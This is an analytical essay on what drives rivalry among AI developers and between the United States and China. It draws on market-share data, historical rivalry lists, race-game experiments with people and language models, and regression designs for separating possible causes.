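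#### Usage spread across more developers

Customers have also spread out across developers. Economists measure concentration by squaring each seller's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the "effective number" of sellers, the number of equally large sellers that would produce the same concentration. On OpenRouter, Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers increased 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Using a different mix of sources, Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, on a scale where a monopoly is 10,000. That is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal competitors to 4.8. Demirer and colleagues found that concentration among developers was fairly stable during 2025, so much of the spread on OpenRouter may have happened in 2026.

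The effect of a crowded frontier on rivalry is uncertain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a race is most likely between actors that are nearly level, and there are now more such pairs. But a developer that loses customers to seven competitors has less reason to single out any one of them than a developer that loses them all to the same company. Crowding could therefore increase racing while reducing rivalry. The data can't settle this, because Raman and colleagues measured neither racing nor rivalry. They also say that their results don't show that leaderboards caused the convergence. A separate test is needed to tell whether a developer was reacting to lost customers or learning from a competitor's published work.

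### American and Chinese models in the same countries

American and Chinese developers sell little in each other's countries, but they increasingly compete in other markets. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the platform OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that over half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States. Chinese open models' share of the platform's weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

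Chinese models took a lasting lead over American ones around 19 March 2026, according to JDN, and had nearly two-thirds of usage in July. Low prices explain more of this rise than free versions do, since free versions made up only 10% of OpenRouter's traffic. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for one of OpenAI's leading models and $4 for one of Anthropic's. American companies have responded with cheaper models. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) thinks future revenue could also move away from American developers.

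OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. OpenAI has one of the largest AI businesses in the world but has never led on OpenRouter in any month, probably because its customers mostly buy from it directly. OpenRouter's data also leave out usage by companies that download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines.

#### Requests, tokens or money

Measured market shares depend on whether requests or tokens are counted, even on one platform in one week. From 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models received about 48% of requests on OpenRouter, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, the Dong-A Ilbo reports. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones in the same week, more than four to one.

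The token totals seem to cover only the most popular models. The top five, all Chinese, account for about 82 trillion tokens of the Chinese total, and 39% of the week's 172 trillion tokens are in neither country's total. The American share is therefore probably higher than reported. The later figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which give Chinese models 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, probably have the same problem.

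A third measure is spending. If Chinese tokens in the October count had cost 15 cents per million and American tokens $2, customers would have spent about $13 million on Chinese models and $38 million on American ones. By this estimate, the United States leads by nearly three to one in spending, although China leads by more than four to one in tokens. The prices are only illustrative, because output costs more than input and many Chinese models cost more than DeepSeek's cheapest.

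Revenue is usually the best unit for measuring market overlap between firms, because losing revenue hurts them. Tokens may be better for states, since governments care about which country's technology other countries rely on, even when it earns little.

#### What governments could gain abroad

If Kleinman and colleagues' results carry over to AI, countries that gain from progress in Chinese models should move somewhat closer to China politically. Washington would then have a reason to worry about cheap Chinese models even if American companies lost little revenue to them. China's offer of open-source AI to developing countries fits the same reasoning.

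China can't switch off an open model that a hospital in Kenya has already downloaded, so this kind of dependence doesn't give China the same leverage as control of chips. The hospital still gains whenever Chinese developers release a better model, and Kleinman and colleagues' measure captures that gain. Their evidence comes from trade in general, though, and AI models are still a tiny part of most countries' imports. Nobody has tested whether using a country's models changes how a government votes.

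### Which markets to count

The answer depends on which markets a researcher puts together. In an invented example, suppose customers in the United States, China and all other countries each spend 100 on AI. American developers earn 95 in the United States, nothing in China and 60 elsewhere. Chinese developers earn the rest, which is 5, 100 and 40. Chen's measure then gives these results:

| Markets counted | Overlap seen from American developers | Overlap seen from Chinese developers |
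| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole world as one market | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Three separate markets | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Third countries only | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Treating the world as one market exaggerates overlap, because it counts sales in Beijing and Chicago as if the developers were competing for the same customers. Measuring the American, Chinese and third-country markets separately corrects this, but the two protected home markets then dominate the result. American and Chinese developers overlap little in those markets, partly because of the rivalry, so the low score would make two hostile countries look as if they hardly compete. Third countries are the best place to test whether overlap makes the United States and China rivals, because neither government alone decides which models customers there may use.

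Nvidia's position in China shows how much policy can change the overlap score. Huawei sells mainly in China, so if Chinese chipmakers replace foreign ones there as fast as UBS expects, Huawei's overlap with foreign chipmakers will fall from about 0.6 in 2025 to 0.1 in 2028. Nvidia's overlap with Huawei was always small. It would be 0.02 if 10% of Nvidia's sales were in China and Huawei had a fifth of that market. Yet Nvidia's chief executive has argued strongly against losing the Chinese market, which suggests that he cares about future sales there, and perhaps about Huawei later selling chips in other countries. The score leaves out both because it is based on current sales.

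For firms, a market should be defined by which products customers can substitute for one another. Coding agents, consumer chatbots and direct access to models for programmers are separate markets, because a company that wants software written can't use a consumer subscription instead. The best evidence that two products belong in one market is that customers switch between them when one improves or gets cheaper. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't always happen when two developers sell similar products.

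Researchers should also settle on market definitions before looking at who the rivals are. Someone free to merge and split categories could find one definition under which OpenAI and Anthropic overlap more than any other pair, and another under which Google is the closest competitor of both.

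## Other causes: power, past hostility, military stakes and falling behind

Two states that sell AI to the same foreign customers are usually both large and technically advanced, and such states had reasons to fear each other long before AI. If one of those reasons led to both the rivalry and the overlapping markets, the two would occur together even though neither caused the other. The same problem applies to the links between rivalry and shared chips, data or location. The most likely hidden causes are past hostility, near-equal power, ideology, the expected military use of AI, and the belief that whoever wins will stay ahead.

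### Past hostility and the argument from dates

svmiller's *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, a table on the code-sharing site GitHub, holds an older version of the historical list of rival states. It dates the US–China rivalry as Echevarria does, from 1949 to 1972 and again from 1996. The second period has an end year of 2010, but according to peacesciencer's *td_rivalries*, that year only marks rivalries that were still going on when the list came out.

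The current rivalry began in 1996, 24 years before OpenAI's GPT-3 and 26 years before the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips. Ties over AI, such as distilling language models or competing to sell chatbots in Kenya, therefore can't have started it, but they may have intensified it or helped to prolong it. The first rivalry lasted 23 years, and the current one has already lasted 30.

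The people who compiled the list chose the start date by judgement and could have picked a somewhat different year, but even 2006 would be long before large-scale AI. A more serious limit is that the argument covers only how this one rivalry began. It can't show why the rivalry intensified after 2022, or why two companies founded in the past decade became rivals.

Past hostility could cause new hostility because leaders tend to see an old enemy's actions as threats. *The Dynamics of International Rivalry* (Dreyer, 2008) uses data on the issues that divided 173 pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 2000. Dreyer argues that a rivalry may start with one dispute but tends to add others, because each side already sees the other as an enemy. Pairs with more disputes at once were more likely to clash militarily. If he is right, AI is a late addition to a rivalry between the United States and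 China that already included a dispute over Taiwan, and the quarrels over chips, rented computing power and distillation would be results of the rivalry more than causes.

The list also shows how often rivalries resume. Counting Prussia with Germany and the Ottoman Empire with Turkey, about 20 pairs appear twice, among them Britain and Germany, China and Japan, and Russia and the United States. Around 144 pairs ended a first rivalry, so roughly one in seven later began another. The true rate is probably higher, since some first rivalries ended because one of the states disappeared. By comparison, the number of pairs on the whole list, which covers five centuries, equals only about 1% of all possible pairs of today's states.

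This doesn't prove that the memory of hostility causes new hostility. Iran and Iraq were rivals from 1932 to 1939 and again from 1958, but they shared a border throughout, so the same cause may have operated both times. Researchers still have to account for earlier rivalry, because it predicts later rivalry whatever the reason.

### Near-equal power

Rivalry is less likely between states of very unequal power, because the weaker one can do little to the stronger, and the stronger has little reason to watch it. In War on the Rocks, Echevarria leaves North Korea off his list of American rivals for this reason. It threatens the United States with nuclear weapons, but he considers it too weak economically and politically to mount a challenge. Dreyer adds that allies can make up the difference in power. He thinks China and the much weaker Taiwan can be rivals only because the United States supports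 Taiwan.

The historical list can't test this explanation fairly, because it admits only pairs of similar strength, and Bremer's work on equal power concerns war.

Near-equality in AI can't explain the first American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in October 2022, well before Chinese models had nearly caught up. Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, an article about a comparison of the two countries, reports that the best American models outperformed the best Chinese ones by roughly 9% in early 2024 and by under 2% a year later, on the leaderboard now called LM Arena. China's growing economic and military strength could explain the first restrictions, and the narrowing gap in AI may help to explain the later ones.

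Size also inflates the measures of closeness. If all developers sold in a single market, Chen's measure of one developer's market overlap with another would equal the other's market share. Every developer's overlap would be 0.30 with a competitor that had 30% of sales and 0.02 with one that had 2%. Everyone also has more reason to watch a large developer, so a study that left out size could attribute rivalry to market overlap when large actors would attract it anyway.

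### Ideology

The older list classifies the US–China rivalry of 1949–72 as mainly ideological and secondarily positional, and the one since 1996 as only positional. A difference in political systems can't explain the change, because the Communist Party has governed China since 1949, including the 24 years when the list records no rivalry. Vietnam also has a communist government, but the list includes no rivalry between it and the United States. Of the 42 rivalries ongoing in 2010, ten have an ideological element.

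The codes need some caution. peacesciencer's *tss_rivalries* notes that the newer version of the list no longer formally ranks the types and only marks whether each is present. Someone who relied on the older ranking might conclude that ideology dropped out of the US–China relationship in 1996, when it may only have become less important.

Ideology may affect how rivals behave more than who becomes a rival. Dreyer found that disputes over ideology, religion or ethnicity made rivals more likely to fight and to support opponents of each other's governments. A government that expects a rival to use AI against its hold on power has reason for alarm apart from any competition over chips or markets.

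### Expected military use

The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or for an army, and a foreign government usually can't tell which it is doing. The government may prepare for military use, especially if the company that built the model also works for the armed forces.

Bego (2026), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all pursued contracts with the US Department of Defense and allied defence ministries. She also reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego argues that close ties between AI companies and militaries could deepen distrust between countries and speed up the separation of their technology. Her figures show military interest growing, but she doesn't measure distrust, and she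 calls her projections speculative.

The stated reasons for American export controls are stronger evidence that expected military use matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security has justified the controls by citing the chips' military value, and it would have had little reason to restrict chips that were useful only for chatbots. But a government that mainly wanted to protect its companies could give the same reason, since national security is the accepted ground for such controls.

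Role-playing games suggest how these fears might escalate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players acted as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies. The companies usually sided with their own government, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the other from deploying its most powerful AI. Taiwan often came up, and players sometimes used force over it, but it didn't determine the outcome. The facilitators came to think that good endings often required an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, which suggests that players feared for their political systems as well as their military security.

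These are the recollections of the three lead facilitators, not counts from recorded games. The game also gave every player a nationality and a part in a race, so it can't show whether blocs would have formed without those instructions.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reverses the order of causes in the closeness explanations. In its model, a diagram of causes and effects without data, an arms race may begin once a government focuses on how much AI power an adversary has relative to its own. Each side then tries to expand its supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and to damage the other's. Rivalry would therefore lead to the contest over computing power. The order of events between the United States and China fits this explanation better than the idea that chips made them rivals.

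### The belief in a lasting lead

If the loser of an AI race could never catch up, even a small gap would matter a great deal, and each side would have to treat the other's progress as a threat. In a summary, oiip, the Austrian institute that published Späth's paper, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. It adds that other states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building leading models. This would explain why two states race while dozens of others buy AI or adapt existing models.

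But the belief may itself come from the rivalry. Officials who already regard China as an enemy have more reason to think that losing to it would be permanent, and less reason to take comfort in a gap of a few months. In the role-playing games, several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so no single winner emerged. That is weak evidence about the real world, and the belief could cause hostility even if it is false. To treat the belief as a cause, a researcher would need to show that leaders held it before they became hostile, and nobody has done that.

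### How past contests make competitors into rivals

Firms have no armies and seldom fight over territory, but they do have histories with each other. Kilduff and colleagues found that in college basketball, two teams' history with each other mattered to their rivalry, as did their nearness, after accounting for how much rivalry each team felt or attracted in general.

- Teams of similar standing were stronger rivals. For each percentage point of difference in their all-time winning records, rivalry was about 0.05 points lower on the 0–10 scale.
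- Similar universities were stronger rivals too, particularly those with similar academic quality.
- Every ten extra games that two teams had played against each other went with about 0.09 points more rivalry, after allowing for distance.
- Rivalry rose by 0.07 points for each point on an index of how evenly the two had split their games.

Old results counted for more than recent ones. When Kilduff and colleagues included both the all-time record between two teams and their record over the last three seasons in the analysis, only the all-time record clearly predicted rivalry. An even record between two teams also predicted rivalry better than similar standing did.

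The study is the clearest available case in which other factors explain part of the apparent effect of closeness. When the calculation included only location, the effects of distance and of being in the same state were 0.38 and 2.42 points. They fell to 0.25 and 1.79 once the researchers added the number of games, and to 0.19 and 1.05 with all their measures included. Closeness still mattered, but its apparent effect had fallen by half or more. Part of the last drop may come from a change in the sample, because the full calculation needed preseason rankings that one conference doesn't publish.

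Nearby teams may also be rivals because they play each other more. If so, nearness leads to rivalry partly through the number of games, and removing the effect of games makes nearness look less important than it is.

Rivalry can outlast its original cause and change how firms behave. Kilduff and colleagues cite research finding that managers' ideas of who their main competitors were reflected past conditions more than current ones. They also describe how the medical device maker Boston Scientific overpaid for Guidant, largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. If AI companies behave similarly, measuring their current overlap would not explain some of their rivalries.

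### Falling behind in a laboratory race

The state of a race may cause some recklessness, whoever the competitors are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a short version of the race game on people recruited online.

Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

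Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than people facing 60%, and people who took more risk in a separate gambling task didn't play Unsafe more often. After seeing the early results, the researchers added the group with a maximum of 10%. From the second round on, participants in that group played Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with 56% in each of the other two groups.

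The researchers then searched the 2,888 decisions of 338 participants for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When each player's position and own last move were accounted for, the odds were 2.4 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into about 70%. After both players had played Safe, those who were ahead were less likely to play Unsafe in the next round, and those who were behind were more likely to.

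These patterns are exploratory, and the one for position is fragile because it reached statistical significance only when the analysis also included what each person did in the first round. The link with the opponent's last move was less than half as strong in the preregistered analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, and it narrowly missed significance there.

Players who calculated their best moves under the game's rules could also produce both patterns, without any fear of falling behind. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that move adds only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player's expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. A player half a step ahead gains little from more risk, but a player half a step behind must play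 Unsafe to draw level.

#### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano played it 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

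Players with similar averages behaved differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the size of the gap between the players was a far better predictor. Human players also varied much more among themselves. The researchers sorted games into eleven typical patterns of play, and humans showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

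The researchers doubted that the models understood the game. They tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In separate tests, telling a model that the executive it played was cautious or bold changed its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because one sentence in the prompt can change the results this much, they are weak evidence of how a real company would act.

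Neither experiment studied states, or even rivalry. The researchers assigned the opponents, who had no past together and no way to attack each other, and only the person or model that took a risk could lose by it. A government, by contrast, answers to voters or a ruling party, and its accidents could harm other countries. The experiments still show why a study of AI races should record each side's recent conduct and who is behind. One state or firm could cut corners because it saw another do so, even if the two had no chips, data or customers in common.

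### Government money and military ties

An Inkstick article describes a study by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, who asked why the United States and China lead in AI. They marked each country yes or no on five conditions: regulation, government investment, a dynamic private sector, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. They concluded that government investment and military integration mattered most.

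Two cases can't establish this. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 possible combinations, and two countries can cover at most two of them. Both countries also lead in AI, so the study has no country that failed to lead for comparison. The method will therefore make any trait the two share look necessary and any difference between them look unimportant. It would make nuclear weapons or a population above 300 million look essential to leading in AI, since both countries have both.

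How the researchers coded each country can also change the result. They counted the United States as dependent on foreign chips because it uses chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, and China as less dependent because it has invested in making its own. But Chinese developers have relied heavily on Nvidia's chips. If the researchers had coded both countries as dependent, they would have found that dependence on foreign chips was a condition of leadership.

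Other countries make the conclusion less convincing. Bego lists Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine among those with increasingly active defence AI industries, and none of them leads in AI. They may spend too little to lead, but yes-or-no coding can't record how much a government spends. Inkstick itself notes the small number of cases and the crude coding, and the study proposes including the European Union, Japan and India in future work.

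Even if government money and military ties explained who leads in AI, they wouldn't explain who is hostile to whom. Two allies could both spend heavily on military AI and welcome each other's progress. To explain rivalry, a researcher would have to compare pairs of states and test whether hostility is greater where each side's AI companies work closely with its military.

### What any test must include

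To test whether closeness causes rivalry, researchers have to measure the other possible causes for the same pairs of states or firms. For each cause, the table lists suggested measures for states and firms, and the kind of closeness researchers could most easily mistake it for.

| Other cause | Two states | Two firms | Easily mistaken for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and near-equal power | Each side's economic output and military spending, and the ratio between them | Each side's revenue, and the gap between their best models | Market overlap |
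| Past hostility | Earlier rivalry, and years since the last dispute | Founders who left one firm for the other, lawsuits, years of direct competition | Geographic closeness |
| Ideology | Difference in political systems | Public disagreement over how to build AI | Separate data and home markets |
| Military stakes | Defence spending on AI, and military contracts held by AI companies | Bids for the same defence contracts | Contested chips |
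| Belief in a lasting lead | Strategy documents and private statements by officials | Executives' statements to staff and investors | Contested chips |
| State of the race | Which side is behind, and what the other did recently | The same, from release dates and safety testing | Shared data, which can narrow the gap |

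## Testing which cause is at work

The candidate causes of rivalry often occur together, so researchers usually use regression to estimate how much rivalry changes with one cause while the others stay the same. The results are hard to trust, though, because rivalry can change how close two actors are, and because a few countries and companies appear in most of the pairs that matter.

### A regression for pairs

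For two actors i and j in year t, the basic model is:

R(i,j,t) = β₁G(i,j) + β₂C(i,j,t−1) + β₃D(i,j,t−1) + β₄M(i,j,t−1) + γX(i,j,t−1) + a(i,t) + b(j,t) + p(i,j) + e(i,j,t)

One state or firm's rivalry towards another in a given year depends on how close the two are, other causes, each one's general characteristics, and lasting features of the pair.

- **R** is how strongly i treats j as a rival, such as the average rating from 0 to 10 that i's staff give j. Each pair has two scores a year, because j's staff may answer differently.
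- **G, C, D and M** measure closeness in geography, computing power, data and markets. Each β is the change in rivalry that goes with a one-unit rise in that measure. If β₄ is 3, a market overlap score that is 0.1 higher goes with 0.3 points more rivalry.
- **X** stands for the other causes, such as the gap between the two sides' best models, and γ for their effects.
- **a and b** are fixed effects for the actors. The term a(i,t) covers everything about i that year that affects how it treats all the others, and b(j,t) covers everything about j that affects how all the others treat it.
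- **p** is a fixed effect for the pair, which covers whatever about i and j together stays the same over the years, such as an old grievance between founders.
- **e** is the part of rivalry that the model leaves unexplained.

The model takes most closeness measures from the year before, so that this year's hostility can't change the numbers that should explain it.

Like the adjustment to the staff survey, the actor effects remove the rivalry that a developer feels or attracts in general. This includes the effect of size, because everyone watches a big developer. The researcher can still estimate the effect of a gap in size or capability between two developers, because the gap differs from pair to pair.

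The pair effect makes the regression compare each pair with its own past. Suppose the market overlap between A and B rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and A's rating of B rises from 6 to 7. In the same year, the overlap between C and D stays at 0.2, and C's rating of D rises from 3 to 3.5. A's rating rose by 0.5 more than C's while the overlap rose by 0.2 more, so, leaving the actor effects aside, the estimate of β₄ is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate doesn't depend on A and B having been stronger rivals to begin with.

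Pair effects absorb anything that never changes, and headquarters rarely move, so the effect of geography, β₁, cannot be estimated with pair effects in the model. To estimate it, a researcher has to leave them out, compare different pairs, and measure past hostility and every other lasting difference directly. It makes sense to run the model without pair effects for geography and with them for the other three drivers.

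Pair effects also cause trouble if the researcher codes rivalry only as yes or no. The United States and China have been strategic rivals continuously since 1996, so this code would show no change after 2022, however much their hostility over AI grew. The regression would then count the most important pair as evidence that closeness makes no difference. The researcher can avoid this by scoring rivalry on a graded scale.

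The model needs a lot of data. Ten developers rating each other in five yearly surveys would produce 450 scores, and the fixed effects alone would use up 166 of them. The remaining 284 would still come from only ten developers.

### Separating learning from business stealing

Firms can be close in the technology they use or in the customers they sell to, and they are often close in both. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, found a way to separate the two. They did not study hostility, but their method is the best available one to follow for testing the four drivers against each other.

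Firms with similar technology can learn from a firm's research, but the research may also draw customers away from its competitors. A 2007 draft of *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen) gives an example. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola were all close in technology, as their patents and joint research showed. But only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors.

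The draft works out what a firm should experience when each kind of neighbour does more research:

| Outcome for the firm | A neighbour in technology does more research | A competitor for its customers does more research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market value | Rises | Falls |
| Patents and productivity | Rise | No direct effect |
| Its own research | Could go either way | Could go either way |

Business stealing should therefore show up clearly only in market value. Rivalry can also affect patents slightly, because a firm may file more of them to defend itself when a competitor does more research.

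#### Two pools of other firms' research

To measure closeness in technology, the researchers took each firm's shares of patents across 426 technology classes and calculated the overlap score for each pair. For closeness in markets, they did the same with shares of sales across industries. They then added up other firms' research, weighted by each score:

learning pool of firm i = sum over other firms j of (technology overlap of i and j × j's accumulated research)

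market pool of firm i = sum over other firms j of (market overlap of i and j × j's accumulated research)

Suppose firm A has two neighbours. B has accumulated research worth 100, a technology overlap with A of 0.9 and a market overlap of 0.1. C has research worth 50 and overlaps of 0.2 and 0.8. A's learning pool is 0.9 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 100, and its market pool is 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. If B adds research worth 20, the learning pool grows by 18 and the market pool by 2. If C adds the same amount, they grow by 4 and 16. With many such firms, a regression can estimate the effect of each pool separately.

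This works only if the two pools don't always move together. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the study to 1,985 American firms and to 2015, and found a correlation of 0.43 between the pools (measured in logarithms), which leaves plenty of independent variation. It also used each firm's sales shares from the previous five years instead of the whole period, because successful research changes what a firm sells later. A study of AI rivalry should measure market overlap the same way.

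#### Tax credits as outside variation

Closeness could still be misleading, because if a discovery makes a field more promising, every firm in it does more research and becomes more valuable, even if none learns from the others.

Bloom and colleagues needed changes in research that had nothing to do with how promising a field was, and they found them in American tax incentives. States offer different tax credits for research and change them at different times. Lucking and colleagues calculate the part of the cost of research that depends on taxes like this:

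tax cost of research = (1 − credit rate − tax rate) / (1 − tax rate)

With a 30% tax rate and no credit, the result is 1. A 10% credit lowers it to 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. The result differs between firms because their laboratories are in different states. The researchers infer the laboratories' locations from inventors' addresses on patents.

Suppose a state raises its research tax credit and firm C, which has laboratories there, does more research as a result. The credit did not directly affect A's field, so if A's market value then falls, C's research probably caused the fall. The researchers apply this reasoning to every firm. They predict each firm's two pools from its neighbours' tax costs, weighted by the two overlap scores. They also account for the firm's own tax cost, since it may benefit from the same credit.

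#### What they found

The 2013 study used data on about 700 American firms for the years up to 2001. Both effects were present, but learning outweighed business stealing by enough that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Using data for a longer period, Lucking and colleagues estimate a return of 58% for society and 14% for the firm.

*Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) supports the finding on learning with a different kind of outside variation. It compares firms just below and just above a size limit for tax relief on research. The relief led firms to do more research and file more patents for up to seven years, and firms working on similar technologies also became more innovative.

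Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, disputes how Bloom and colleagues convert business stealing into gains and losses for society. Okumura argues that society gains or loses when production moves between firms with different gaps between price and cost, whereas Bloom and colleagues treat the output that an innovator takes from competitors as a mere transfer. Okumura estimates that research is worth 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm, compared with 2.62 under the earlier accounting for the same economy. Okumura uses Bloom and colleagues' own estimates of learning, so the dispute does not affect their method of separating learning from business stealing.

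Rivalry depends on how much a competitor loses, whatever society gains. Bloom and colleagues assumed that half of that loss came from selling less, but Okumura puts the share at about three-quarters for a typical innovation.

Firms tended to do more research when their competitors for the same customers did, and this is the result that comes closest to racing. The evidence for it was weak in the 2007 draft and somewhat stronger in the longer data. The pattern fits the idea that market overlap speeds up development, but a firm could respond this way without singling out any one competitor.

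#### Using the pattern for AI

A study of AI developers could include scores for data overlap and market overlap in the same regression and look for pairs of developers that overlap in only one. A university laboratory may train on the same web text as OpenAI and sell nothing. Two companies may both sell coding agents, one trained on public code and the other on its customers' private code. If staff rate each other as strong rivals only in pairs like the coding companies, then rivalry depends on shared customers rather than shared data.

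The tax method is hard to apply to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their main laboratories in San Francisco, so a change in California's tax credit would affect them almost equally, and researchers would learn nothing about either company from it. They need a change that affects one developer but not a similar one.

### When rivalry changes closeness

A strong link between closeness and rivalry could also mean that rivalry changes closeness. For states, the best evidence of this comes from Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the historical list of rivalries to explain how much countries trade. Their regression has the same fixed effects as the model above, for each exporter in each year, each importer in each year and each pair, and it also accounts for wars, alliances and trade agreements.

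A strategic rivalry reduced trade between two countries by about 17% on average, on top of any effect of war. The size of the effect depends on how many of the four types of rivalry apply:

| Number of types | Change in trade |
| --- | --- |
| One | No measurable effect |
| Two | About 30% lower |
| Three | 53–64% lower |
| Four | About 68% lower in one calculation, too uncertain to measure in another |

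The timing supports the view that rivalry came before the fall in trade. Trade didn't fall in the run-up to a rivalry, and two years before one began it was about 8% higher than expected, perhaps because firms were stocking up. The effect on trade was close to zero in the first ten years, and after that trade was about 25% lower. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest that firms wait until a rivalry looks permanent before they change suppliers.

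A 17% fall in trade caused by rivalry is enough to reverse the apparent effect of closeness. Suppose that trade makes rivalry more likely among 100 invented pairs of countries. Fifty pairs trade 100 each, and ten of them become rivals. The other 50 trade 60 each, and five of them become rivals. Before the rivalries start, the future rivals trade 87 on average, and the pairs that never become rivals trade 79. After rivalry cuts the rivals' trade by 17%, they average 72. A researcher who looked only at the later figures would wrongly conclude that trade prevents rivalry.

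The effect varied widely between periods, however. During the Cold War, a rivalry cut trade by about 75%. From 1990 to 2019, the average effect was close to zero, although rivalries of two or more types still reduced trade. From 2001 to 2019, rivals traded about 17% more than expected, a result that was barely statistically significant.

None of these figures applies directly to the United States and China. If their rivalry is only positional, the table predicts no fall in trade. The two countries were rivals throughout 2001–2019, so the pair effect absorbs their rivalry and the estimate for those years comes entirely from other countries. The data also end before the American chip controls of 2022.

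The effect also concerns only trade between two countries, which is similar to one side's dependence on the other's chips but differs from competition for customers in third countries. Rivalry need not reduce that competition, and could increase it if each side tries to win those countries over.

The best remedy is to measure closeness before the rivalry starts. Researchers can do this for AI companies that become rivals from now on, provided someone records their suppliers, data and customers today. It is too late to do this for the United States and China, so a researcher can only ask whether changes in closeness made their rivalry more or less intense. That requires changes in closeness that the rivalry did not cause, like those from cheaper air travel, which Kleinman and colleagues used in their study of trade and political alignment.

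### Pairs that share a country

A regression normally treats each pair of countries as a separate piece of evidence. But the US-China and India-China pairs both include China, so anything unusual about China affects both.

The United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and Brazil form 15 pairs. Suppose for illustration that China's pairs with the United States, India and Japan are the only rivalries. Suppose also that a driver, such as heavy reliance on rented foreign chips by one side, is present in all five of China's pairs and in no others. Every rivalry then occurs where the driver is present, which looks like strong evidence that the driver causes rivalry.

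If the pairs were independent, the 15 × 14 × 13 / 6 = 455 ways to place three rivalries among 15 pairs would be equally likely. All three rivalries fall among China's five pairs in 5 × 4 × 3 / 6 = 10 of those ways. The probability of such a match by chance would be 10/455, or about 0.02, which most researchers would call statistically significant.

Alternatively, the researcher can keep the pattern of rivalries, in which one central state has three rivals, and reassign the six countries' names at random. The driver stays with China's pairs, so the match is perfect only when the name "China" lands on the central state. The probability of this is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is too high for the match to count as meaningful evidence.

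The answers differ because 10/455 is the probability of two coincidences together. All three rivalries involve the same state in 60 of the 455 arrangements, and the probability that this state is the one with the driver is 1/6 (60/455 × 1/6 = 10/455). Rivalries may cluster around one state for many reasons, such as its size, its borders or its government, so the clustering is not evidence for chips in particular. Shuffling the names keeps the clustering in every shuffle and tests only whether the driver belongs to the right state.

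Adding states would strengthen the test slowly. With 20 states and the same pattern, shuffling gives 1/20, or 0.05, while treating pairs as independent gives less than 0.001. Rivalries that don't all involve one state would help more. If the six states formed three separate rival pairs, and the driver were present in exactly those pairs, shuffling would give 1/15, or about 0.07.

A computer can do the same with real data, in a procedure that network researchers call the quadratic assignment procedure:

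1. Run the regression and note the estimate for the driver.
2. Shuffle the actors' names in the table of rivalry scores, moving each actor's row and column together so that the pattern of rivalries survives.
3. Run the regression again, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often a shuffled estimate is at least as large as the original one.

If the regression includes other causes, a common version of the permutation test first removes the part of the driver that those causes predict, then shuffles only what is left.

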